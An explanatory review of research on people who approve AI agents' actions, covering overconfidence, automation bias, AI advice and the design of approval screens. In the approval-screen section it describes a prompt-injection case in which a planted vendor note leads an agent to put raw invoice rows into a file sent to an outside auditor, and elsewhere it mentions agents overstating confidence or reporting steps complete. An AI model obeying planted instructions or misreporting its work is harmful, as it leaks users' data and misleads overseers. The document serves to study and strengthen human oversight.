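People can also be too confident when nobody hides the difficulty. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017), 410 people solved anagrams in a game with three levels. The first level was long and easy, and 357 people passed it. They could then stop and keep €10, or try a harder level. If they failed it, they would get €4. If they passed, they would get €14 and the option of playing for €26. On the whole, players were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones.

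The slowest third of the players fared worst. Of the 102 who passed the first level, about 55 attempted the next one, and only 5 passed it. Even a player who was sure of winning the €26 afterwards would have needed a 27% chance of passing to make the attempt worthwhile on average, and these players passed about 9% of the time. Some may have continued because they enjoyed the game, but they had seen on the screen how many anagrams they would need to solve, and they had learned how fast they were over the previous nine rounds.

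Agent sessions often follow the same pattern, with a long series of easy requests followed by a difficult one. But this comparison is only suggestive, because the anagram players were predicting their own success, while approvers are judging someone else's work.

Choosing more expert approvers should reduce the number of mistakes, but it may not make the remaining ones easier to spot. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other subjects. The students got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was no better in their own field. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts with other people in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers, but when they were wrong they were at least as confident as the nonexperts.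 A senior engineer's confident approval is therefore more likely to be right than a beginner's, but her confidence is no better a guide to which of her approvals are wrong.

An evaluator could test the idea about hidden difficulty with four kinds of seeded request: harmless and simple, harmful and simple, harmless and complicated, and harmful and complicated. The two simple requests should look the same, with the evidence that distinguishes them one click away. For example, both could show the same command, which runs against a test database in one case and the live database in the other. If the reasoning above is right, people will be about as confident when they wrongly approve the harmful simple request as when they rightly approve the harmless one, and noticeably less confident about both complicated requests. If confidence also falls for the harmful simple request, people are sensing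 something that the argument assumes they can't.

### Approving because nothing looks wrong

Approvals and rejections also depend on different kinds of evidence. A person who rejects a command can usually point to something, such as the name of a password file, while a person who approves it is often relying only on not having seen a problem.

Experiments on vision suggest that people are worse at judging the reliability of their answer when they answer that nothing is there. *The Subjective Experience of Object Recognition* (Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues, 2014) compared two tasks with pictures that were hard to see. In one, people decided whether an object was there, and in the other they decided which category it belonged to. The researchers adjusted the tasks so that people were equally accurate in both. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well when people were deciding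 whether an object was there, and the difference came from the trials on which they correctly answered that nothing was.

Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct Neural Contributions to Metacognition for Detecting, but Not Discriminating Visual Stimuli*, scanned people's brains while they looked for a faint striped pattern in visual noise. Here too, people's confidence was less informative when they answered "no" than when they answered "yes". The usual explanation is that when people see a pattern, they can base their confidence on how strong the evidence is. When they see nothing, they have to reason that they would have seen the pattern if it had been there. That depends on how well they were looking and how visible the pattern would have been, which they may not know.

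An approver who finds no fault in a command is making a similar inference, that she would have noticed if something were wrong. This is sound if she has read the command and the fault would be visible in it, but not if the fault is in a file she hasn't opened, and the two cases may feel the same to her. Many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants seem to have made the unsound inference when their general checks found nothing.

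These vision experiments therefore give a reason to expect that confidence will separate correct decisions from mistaken ones less well among approvals than among rejections. They do not predict that approvals will be more overconfident. People in such experiments tend to be less sure when they report that nothing is there, so their confidence may be reasonable on average even though it does little to show which reports are correct.

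Judging a shell command also differs greatly from judging a striped patch. The patch appears briefly and the viewer can only look at it, whereas an approver can open files, run tests and ask the agent questions. If she lists the files that a command will delete and finds only temporary ones, she has positive evidence that the command is safe, and her confidence may become more informative. No study of approval gates has yet tested this.

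### When people are right to be sure

Certainty deserves much more trust in other settings. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a study by Sieber (1974), in which 20 students gave probabilities for every option in a multiple-choice exam. The students put the entire probability on one option in 77% of their answers, and 98.7% of those answers were right. When certain, they were about fifteen times less likely to be wrong than the people who were certain of their quiz answers. The students had presumably studied the material, and the questions came from a course exam rather than being chosen for a researcher's interest.

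Eyewitnesses are a more surprising example, because courts have often distrusted their confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, reviewed experiments in which people saw a staged or filmed crime and later tried to pick the culprit out of a lineup. When the lineup followed good practice, high-confidence identifications of the suspect were usually more than 95% accurate. Witnesses with low confidence were much less accurate.

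Under good practice, the lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the others. The person running it doesn't know who the suspect is, and tells the witness that the culprit may not be there. The witness states their confidence at once, before anyone can comment on the choice. Wixted and Wells limit their conclusion to this first test, because later identifications can reflect what the witness has seen or heard since.

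Approving an agent's action differs from this in several ways:

- **The witness recognises something.** A confident identification rests on a strong match between a face and a memory. An approval often rests on the absence of any visible problem. Lineups contain a similar case, when the witness says that none of the people is the culprit, and there the witness's confidence is a much poorer guide to accuracy.
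- **Guessing usually shows.** In a lineup of six, a witness who picks at random will choose an innocent stand-in five times out of six, and the police will know it was a mistake. Wixted and Wells count only identifications of the suspect, so most random guesses never enter their figures. An approver who guesses "yes" is indistinguishable from one who has checked.
- **Nobody recommends an answer.** The person running the lineup can't hint at the suspect, even by accident. An agent proposes the action itself and often explains why it is a good idea.
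- **The witness does it once.** An approver may answer dozens of similar requests in an afternoon, and nearly all of the earlier ones were harmless.

The reliability of a confident identification also depends on the share of lineups that contain the culprit, just as the reliability of a confident approval depends on the base rate of harmful actions. In most of the experiments, about half the lineups contained the culprit. If police lineups contained the culprit less often than that, even confident identifications would be wrong more often than in the experiments.

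Approval gates also usually lack feedback. Plous (1993) reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. A person who approves an action with a silent defect may never find out. But these experts also have years of practice at stating probabilities, so feedback alone may not explain their accuracy.

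### Features to look for

An evaluator choosing which actions to seed, audit or study first can look for the features below. "Tested" means researchers recorded the confidence of people reviewing an AI's work when the feature was present. "Inferred" means the case for the feature rests on evidence from other kinds of judgment, or on reasoning about how approval works.

| Feature of the action | Why confidence may mislead | Status |
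|---|---|---|
| The fault triggers no failed test or warning | A general check finds nothing and reassures the approver | Tested: people who missed silent defects were nearly as confident as those who fixed them |
| The description leaves out something the action does or requires | The approver judges the description instead of the action | Tested: such comments raised confidence in AI-written assertions without improving accuracy |
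| The screen marks a step as complete because the agent reported it complete | The mark looks the same beside right and wrong work | Tested, but with only 12 people and several changes to the display at once |
| The harm depends on a file or setting that the approver can't see | The same command is safe on most days | Inferred from deceptive quiz questions and Grigorev's accident |
| A rare dangerous case looks like a common harmless one | Clues that are usually good point to the wrong answer | Inferred from quiz questions and from the doctors in Meyer and colleagues' study |
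| The only reason to approve is that nothing looks wrong | The approver can't tell how likely she was to notice a fault | Inferred from vision experiments, which concern discrimination and not overconfidence |
| A difficult action follows a long run of easy ones | Earlier success raises expectations | Inferred from the anagram game of Lévy-Garboua and colleagues |
| The approver will probably never learn the outcome | Mistakes don't correct her confidence | Inferred from the good calibration of forecasters and others who get regular feedback |

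## How AI advice changes an approver's confidence

An approval request is also a recommendation, so the approver sees an answer before forming her own. Researchers have studied machine recommendations for decades, first in aircraft cockpits and later with AI systems that suggest diagnoses or answer questions. Most experiments measured only mistakes, but in several, researchers also asked people how sure they were.

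### Relying on a machine instead of looking

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly automated aircraft in test scenarios that gave them chances to make this mistake. An approver shows the same bias if she reads an agent's statement that the tests pass and approves the code without opening the results.

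Complacency is a failure to keep watch. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A developer is complacent if he answers email while an agent works and doesn't notice that it is editing the wrong project. Unlike habituation to prompts, this can happen even if no approval prompt appears.

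Relying on a machine can also be sensible. Suppose checking an action takes two minutes and one action in 100 is wrong. If a wrong action takes half an hour to undo, skipping the check adds an average of 18 seconds of repair work per action, so the approver should skip it. If a wrong action takes a whole working day to undo, skipping adds nearly five minutes on average, so she should check. An evaluator therefore can't call a skipped check automation bias without knowing how often the agent is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

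Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the automated system didn't flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in 80 students at a simulated flight display. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

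The aid gave no instruction for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed only 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map, and students followed 3.92 of the six on average. These students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%. So people can doubt a system in general and still follow its recommendation in a particular case. Overall, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

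A false approval is usually a commission error, because the approver accepts an action the agent wrongly recommended. An omission error can contribute, as when she assumes a command is safe because no automated guard has raised a warning. But rejecting a harmless command because a guard wrongly flagged it is also a commission error, so automation bias doesn't always favour approval.

Experts also make commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

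### A ready answer in place of "I don't know"

Those figures concern decisions, and people can follow a machine's suggestion without feeling sure of it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured confidence too. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animated film. Everyone could decline to answer, and some also had access to an AI. The researchers deliberately chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong.

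One of the experiments recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Right answers | Declined to answer | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 17% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 10% | 1% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 33% | 21% | 37.7 |
| AI available, payment | 17% | 2% | 73.5 |

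Unpaid people with AI advice were right about a third as often as unpaid people without it, but were about two and a half times as confident. With payment, people with AI advice were nearly twice as confident as people without it. If the confidence ratings represent percentages, people without AI advice were almost perfectly calibrated on average, while unpaid people with it were overconfident by about 66 percentage points.

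The results don't show that AI makes people this overconfident in ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an AI that is usually right. Someone whose usual AI system is right three times in four has good reason to be about 75% sure of its answers, and she would be well calibrated on ordinary questions. But the results do show that people can accept an AI's wrong answer even when they know the right one or could work it out, since fewer people answered correctly when AI was available.

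The payment made people consult the AI slightly less often and give more right answers, but it barely affected their confidence when AI was available. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as an agent's proposal does. Unpaid participants declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

An approver's equivalent of saying "I don't know" is to open a file or ask a colleague before answering. A developer who would admit she didn't know how to clean up a database may still approve the agent's command to do it, because she no longer has to come up with a command herself.

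### Agreement with a first impression

AI can also raise confidence by agreeing with what someone already thinks. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, people became much more confident when an AI agreed with their diagnosis, but hardly less confident when it contradicted them. Many of those it contradicted switched to the AI's diagnosis and were about as sure of it as they had been of their own. The paper attributes this uneven effect on confidence to confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports one's existing view.

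But a perfectly rational person could show a similar pattern. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then:

- Chance that both are right when they agree = (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 90%
- Chance that the AI is right when they disagree = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

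If the AI agrees with her, her confidence should therefore rise from 70% to 90%. If it disagrees, she should switch to the AI's answer and be 63% confident in it, only 7 points less than she originally was in her own answer.

This calculation assumes that the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes. If the same questions mislead both of them, their agreement is much weaker evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes data on how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors carried out 260 simulated consultations. The AI produced suggestions in all of them, but the doctors could see the suggestions in only some. When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who couldn't see them still gave a matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could,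 although the difference may be chance. So when a doctor and an AI agree on a wrong diagnosis, the case itself has often misled both.

An approver's mistakes are probably tied even more closely to the agent's, since much of what she knows about an action comes from the agent. If the agent has confused the test database with the live one, its summary will repeat the mistake. She may feel surer because the summary matches what she expected, although she has learned nothing new about the database.

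In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists classified mammograms and then looked at them again with an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of cases and their confidence in 19.2%, with confidence rising much more often than it fell. This would be expected if the AI mostly confirmed their first opinion. However, nobody in the study took a second look without AI, so the second look itself may have raised their confidence.

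### Fluent reasons

An agent's reasons usually read well whether the action is right or wrong, so fluent writing may make approvers overconfident, but it has the least direct evidence of any of the influences. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest fluency as a possible explanation for their results, but say that people may simply have trusted the AI, or felt they had less to lose by committing themselves when an answer was available.

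The content of the reasons also matters. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians' trust was appropriate to the AI's competence in 11 of them, and that good explanations were among the factors that helped. But three of those 11 studies also found signs of over-reliance or related biases, particularly when clinicians were short of time or found the explanation highly reassuring. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. This fits Kaufman and colleagues' finding that comments on code raised confidence when they left out a requirement.

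A researcher could isolate the effect of fluency by showing people the same action and reason, written smoothly for some and clumsily for others. If the smooth version made people more confident but no more accurate, the wording alone would explain the extra confidence.

### The AI's own stated confidence

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's confidence moves toward an AI's. In the study, 270 people predicted whether various individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. The AI gave its confidence with each prediction. It was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

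In the middle stage, participants stated their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's for that question, so the AI could only influence them through earlier questions. Their average confidence still moved towards the AI's, and it stayed closer to it in the last stage, when they no longer saw the AI's answers. Their accuracy didn't improve. This shift in confidence was smaller when participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

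Moving towards the AI's confidence helped some people and harmed others, depending on where they stood:

| Participant's confidence during the AI stage | People | Effect of moving closer to the AI's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Too high, but lower than the AI's | 201 | Worse calibration |
| Too high, and higher than the AI's | 25 | Better calibration |
| Too low, and lower than the AI's | 44 | Better calibration, unless they moved too far |

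A person who is right 64% of the time and adopts an AI's confidence of 80% becomes more overconfident if they started at 72%, but less overconfident if they started at 90%. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, but if the AI had been less confident, more of them would have started out more confident than it was.

Confidence also became less useful for telling good judges from poor ones. Before the AI appeared, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). In the later stages the correlation was close to zero.

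These results concern people's confidence in their own predictions, whereas an approver rates a decision that already includes the agent's judgment. One version of Li and colleagues' experiment came closer to this by having participants give a final answer after seeing the AI's. Their average confidence in the final answers was typically within 3 points of the AI's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. That is reasonable if the AI is well calibrated, since someone who adopts the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure. But if an agent is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence in everything, an approver who copies its confidence will be overconfident by 15 points. Her ratings will also all be the same, so they won't help anyone find the wrong approvals.

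In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, when the AI was confident and wrong, people answered correctly 40% of the time and their average confidence was 63%. When the AI was wrong but expressed low confidence, people answered correctly 45% of the time and their average confidence was 56%. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of advice came with different scenarios, which may themselves explain the difference.

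### A plan with steps missing

An agent often presents a whole plan instead of a single answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan four events, including a dinner party and a camping trip. For two of the events, a random half of them saw an AI-written plan from which the researchers had removed three important steps.

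People given the AI's plan covered 55.5% of the points in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people working alone. But they included only 17.9% of the steps that had been removed from the AI's plan, while people working alone included 24.7%. Seeing the plan made people slightly more likely to overlook the steps missing from it. This is an omission error, like the overlooked network restriction in Felder and colleagues' interviews.

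Colombatto and colleagues found clear evidence that seeing an AI's advice raised people's confidence in the AI. They conclude that it also raised people's confidence in themselves, but the average effect on self-confidence was almost exactly zero. The advice only weakened the link between people's confidence before and after planning, which suggests that those who started out unsure gained some confidence and those who started out sure lost some. People who copied more of the AI's plan felt surer afterwards, but they had chosen how much to copy, so the copying may not have caused the added confidence.

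In an earlier experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice. Among those who chose to see it, more confident people tended to write less complete plans. When the researchers assigned advice at random, it didn't disrupt the link between confidence and completeness. The earlier result may therefore reflect the kind of person who asks for advice.

### When accuracy rises too

AI sometimes makes people more confident because it makes them better at the task. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Students who used a language model had the right diagnosis among their top five suggestions 91.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the others, nearly all of whom used Google. Their average confidence was also higher, at 7.0 versus 6.1. This increase doesn't look like overconfidence, although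 the averages don't show how confident the students were in the diagnoses they got wrong.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* measured confidence from 0 to 100, which allows a rough comparison with accuracy. Students who decided alone were right 65.8% of the time and 68.4% confident. Those who used ChatGPT freely were right 72.4% of the time and between 76% and 77% confident, so their overconfidence was only slightly higher, at about 4 points rather than about 3. But they accepted wrong advice more often than a group who had to reflect before relying on ChatGPT, which an organisation would miss if it tracked only average calibration.

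In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed correctly 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Their confidence didn't depend on whether the AI was right, so it would have given little warning when the AI had misled them.

People trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct ones. It's unclear from the trial whether the errors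 also made them more confident. This gap is common in medical research. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed studies of clinicians' performance, their decisions to accept or reject advice, and attitudes such as trust, and found only five that measured all three.

### Rejecting good advice

AI advice doesn't always make people more confident, and people don't always defer to it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people deciding whether to grant parole had an average confidence of 16.36 with an AI's recommendation and 16.60 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

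In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found that people resisted AI advice, especially when it called a statement a lie. They asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents were true, with help from a supposed AI lie detector. On a 100-point scale from lie to truth, participants rated statements the AI called lies an average of 19 points closer to the truth than the AI did. When the AI called a statement true, their ratings were only about 5 points closer to a lie than the AI's.

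Participants also departed further from the AI's accusations the more confident the AI was. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because someone who ignored the AI and always chose the middle of the scale would differ most from its most confident verdicts. But that person would differ equally from accusations and reassurances, while participants differed more from accusations. Loconte and colleagues explain this imbalance partly by people's tendency to assume that others are honest, and partly by the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

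Their resistance made the results worse. In one group, the AI was right 89% of the time. Given one true statement and one lie, its ratings would put the two in the right order 90% of the time, compared with only 76% for the ratings of the people it advised. Even in this group, participants tended to think they were slightly better at the task than the AI.

An agent's request is usually a reassurance that the action is fine, while an automated guard's warning is more like an accusation. If people treat the two differently at an approval gate as well, they will make false approvals by accepting some wrong reassurances and overruling some correct warnings.

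Clinicians also reject good AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they switched to the AI's diagnosis, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Clinicians may also start to ignore a system after seeing it fail. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics lost confidence in an AI tool because a minority of its responses were unsuitable, and they ignored many of its beneficial recommendations.

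### From advice to an agent's actions

Most of these experiments involved a question with a known answer and an AI that suggested one, whereas an approver sees work that an agent has already planned or done. Li and colleagues came closest to this situation in a version of their experiment where the AI made the final decision and people only watched. The participants' confidence moved towards the AI's about as much as when the AI was only an adviser. But they still made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and they couldn't stop the AI from acting.

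Approvers rarely work out for themselves what the agent should do next, so they have less of an independent opinion for the agent to confirm or contradict. They may instead adopt its proposal as their own opinion, as people did with the AI's answers to the film questions. Finished work is also harder to check than a fact about a film, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to AI as its output gets harder to verify. Both differences suggest that an agent could affect an approver's judgment more than advice does.

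However, a participant with a wrong film answer lost ten cents at most, while an approver may lose a database that she is responsible for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Even the ten-cent payment led Marcoccia and colleagues' participants to reject more wrong answers, so higher stakes may make approvers more careful. But the payment hardly lowered participants' confidence, so approvers may make fewer false approvals and still feel just as sure of each one.

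Research on advice also gives a reason to expect people to feel surer when they approve an action than when they reject it, because approving means agreeing with the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' reviewers did feel surer when they approved. This extra confidence would be reasonable with an agent as reliable as the AI in the ear-disease study, but it might not be with one that is often wrong.

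## Designing the approval screen

The designers of an approval gate decide what the approver sees, what she must do before her approval takes effect, and what she learns afterwards. They can use each of these to improve her accuracy, so that she approves fewer harmful actions, or to lower her confidence in the harmful ones she still approves. A change can affect one without helping the other. For example, the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made reviewers more confident but hardly more accurate.

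### Showing what the action would do

Hossain and colleagues tested screens that give the approver more information than an ordinary prompt does, and they use an example about invoices to explain why such screens are needed.

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One of the files, a note from a vendor, contains instructions planted by an attacker. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor.

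Everything in that request looks right. The agent may send files, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, and an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show those contents.

The experiment compared four screens. The plainest had a short description of the action. Another gave the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence. In the invoice example, this last screen quotes the user's restriction and shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the two log entries that support this. The approver then judges whether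 the action breaks the rule.

Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each person approved or denied 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | False approvals | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
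| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The full log cut false approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description, but people took more than twice as long to decide. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts. At 33 seconds each, 40 prompts would take 22 minutes.

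It's less certain that organising the facts into a summary helped. People approved 29 of 120 malicious requests with the summary and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and between requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary lowered false approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The summary is probably better than the log, but it could be slightly worse. Different people used each screen, so a few careless volunteers in the log group could have produced the whole gap. The summary didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

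Hossain and colleagues describe the lower Brier scores as better calibration, but most of the improvement comes from people being right more often. People who saw the short description were right 68.3% of the time, and would have scored 0.216 if they had stated that confidence in every decision. With the summary, people were right 80.8% of the time, and stating that confidence every time would have scored 0.155. Accuracy alone therefore accounts for about 0.061 of the 0.067 drop in the table. These screens are meant to improve accuracy and seem to do so, but there's little sign that they helped people tell which of their decisions were wrong.

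The summary's effect on accuracy also depends on what share of requests is malicious. Suppose that only 2% are, and that people approve and deny each kind at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 1,000 requests, approvers with the short description would let through 11 malicious ones and deny 82 legitimate ones. With the summary, they would let through 5 and deny 139. They would stop six more malicious actions, but they would also wrongly deny 57 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours on the work. Overall accuracy would fall from 91% to 86%, although it rose in the experiment.

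That tradeoff may still be worthwhile if each malicious action would leak a company's invoices, but not if it would only waste a few minutes. The number of extra false rejections is also very uncertain. The estimate comes from a difference of seven decisions in the experiment, so the true number could be zero or more than double. People who rarely see a malicious request would probably also deny fewer requests, both malicious and legitimate.

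A summary can also make an approver confident in a wrong decision. The volunteers saw only correct summaries. In a separate test without people, the program that would produce the summaries flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other six. An approver who reads a reassuring summary of one of the seven missed violations has good reason to feel sure. The program does at least draw on a record of what the agent did rather than on the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people wrong summaries and measure how many they catch.

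Showing the agent's own confidence beside the request is unlikely to help, though it would take less work. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues with 94 people, those who saw an AI's confidence were no more accurate and no better calibrated than those who didn't. They made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong but more when it was right. The approver's own confidence could also shift towards the agent's, as Li and colleagues found.

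### Interrupting an automatic yes

Better information doesn't help someone who approves without reading it. A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or an enforced pause, makes the person stop and think before answering. Doctors used these steps to avoid hasty diagnoses before researchers tried them with AI advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

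| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | – | – |

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%), so they must have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. The averages imply that they were right about 67% of the time in those cases, instead of 72%. At an approval gate, the equivalent would be more false rejections.

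The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a plain wait may work about as well as making people decide first. A wait is also easier to add to an approval gate, because deciding first would require approvers to say what the agent should do next. But 30-second waits on 50 prompts would add up to 25 minutes. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to follow wrong suggestions less with the designs they liked less. Mitchell and colleagues mention this dislike as a drawback of such measures. It is a serious drawback if approvers can switch the prompts off.

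Buçinca and colleagues measured people's decisions but not how confident people were in them. Their results suggest that cognitive forcing could reduce false approvals, but don't show whether it would make people less confident in the false approvals they still give.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) used a harder task, in which people read a conversation and a document and then wrote a reply. When people had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's, they used less of its text, but this didn't offset the harm from the AI's false statements.

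*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *AI Watchdog* also reports its own experiment, in which 150 people tested a browser assistant that detects when a chatbot is steering its user, for example by favouring a brand. People without the assistant followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. An immediate warning cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to type a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which didn't differ reliably from either of the other figures, though with about 30 people in each group the study could have missed a benefit from typing.

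*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people approve an agent's plan. The researchers gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The plans for three of the tasks had a flaw, such as a missing step. Before the final assessment, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

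People asked to consider assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans. They did significantly better than people asked to consider a failed step, but not significantly better than people who just clicked "Proceed". However, when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question appeared to make people less accurate than no question.

The adjusted results may be reversed. They rank the four groups in the opposite order from the raw results, and they show people being more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones, while the raw results show the reverse. Both discrepancies would disappear if the statistical model had predicted mistakes instead of right answers. In that case, people who were asked the assumptions question did better than people who were asked no question. Otherwise they did worse, so the study can't yet justify adding the question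 to an approval screen.

None of these experiments put a forcing question on a prompt to approve an agent's command. A team that tries one should also make checking easy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), with 731 people in total. In those studies, explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. An approver who has to search a dozen files to answer a question will probably guess.

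### Correcting confidence before and after the answer

Ma and colleagues tried to correct people's confidence directly. In an experiment with 241 people, participants predicted without an AI who earned more than $50,000 a year, and stated how sure they were. One group did only this. The others each received one of three kinds of help:

- **Considering the opposite:** Before stating their confidence, people named the facts that might favour the other answer, and the most likely reason their prediction could be wrong.
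- **Betting:** People could bet up to ten coins on each prediction before stating their confidence. Two hundred coins were worth a dollar, so the largest bet was five cents.
- **Feedback:** People first made 20 extra predictions. After each one they learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy, and made the main predictions without further feedback.

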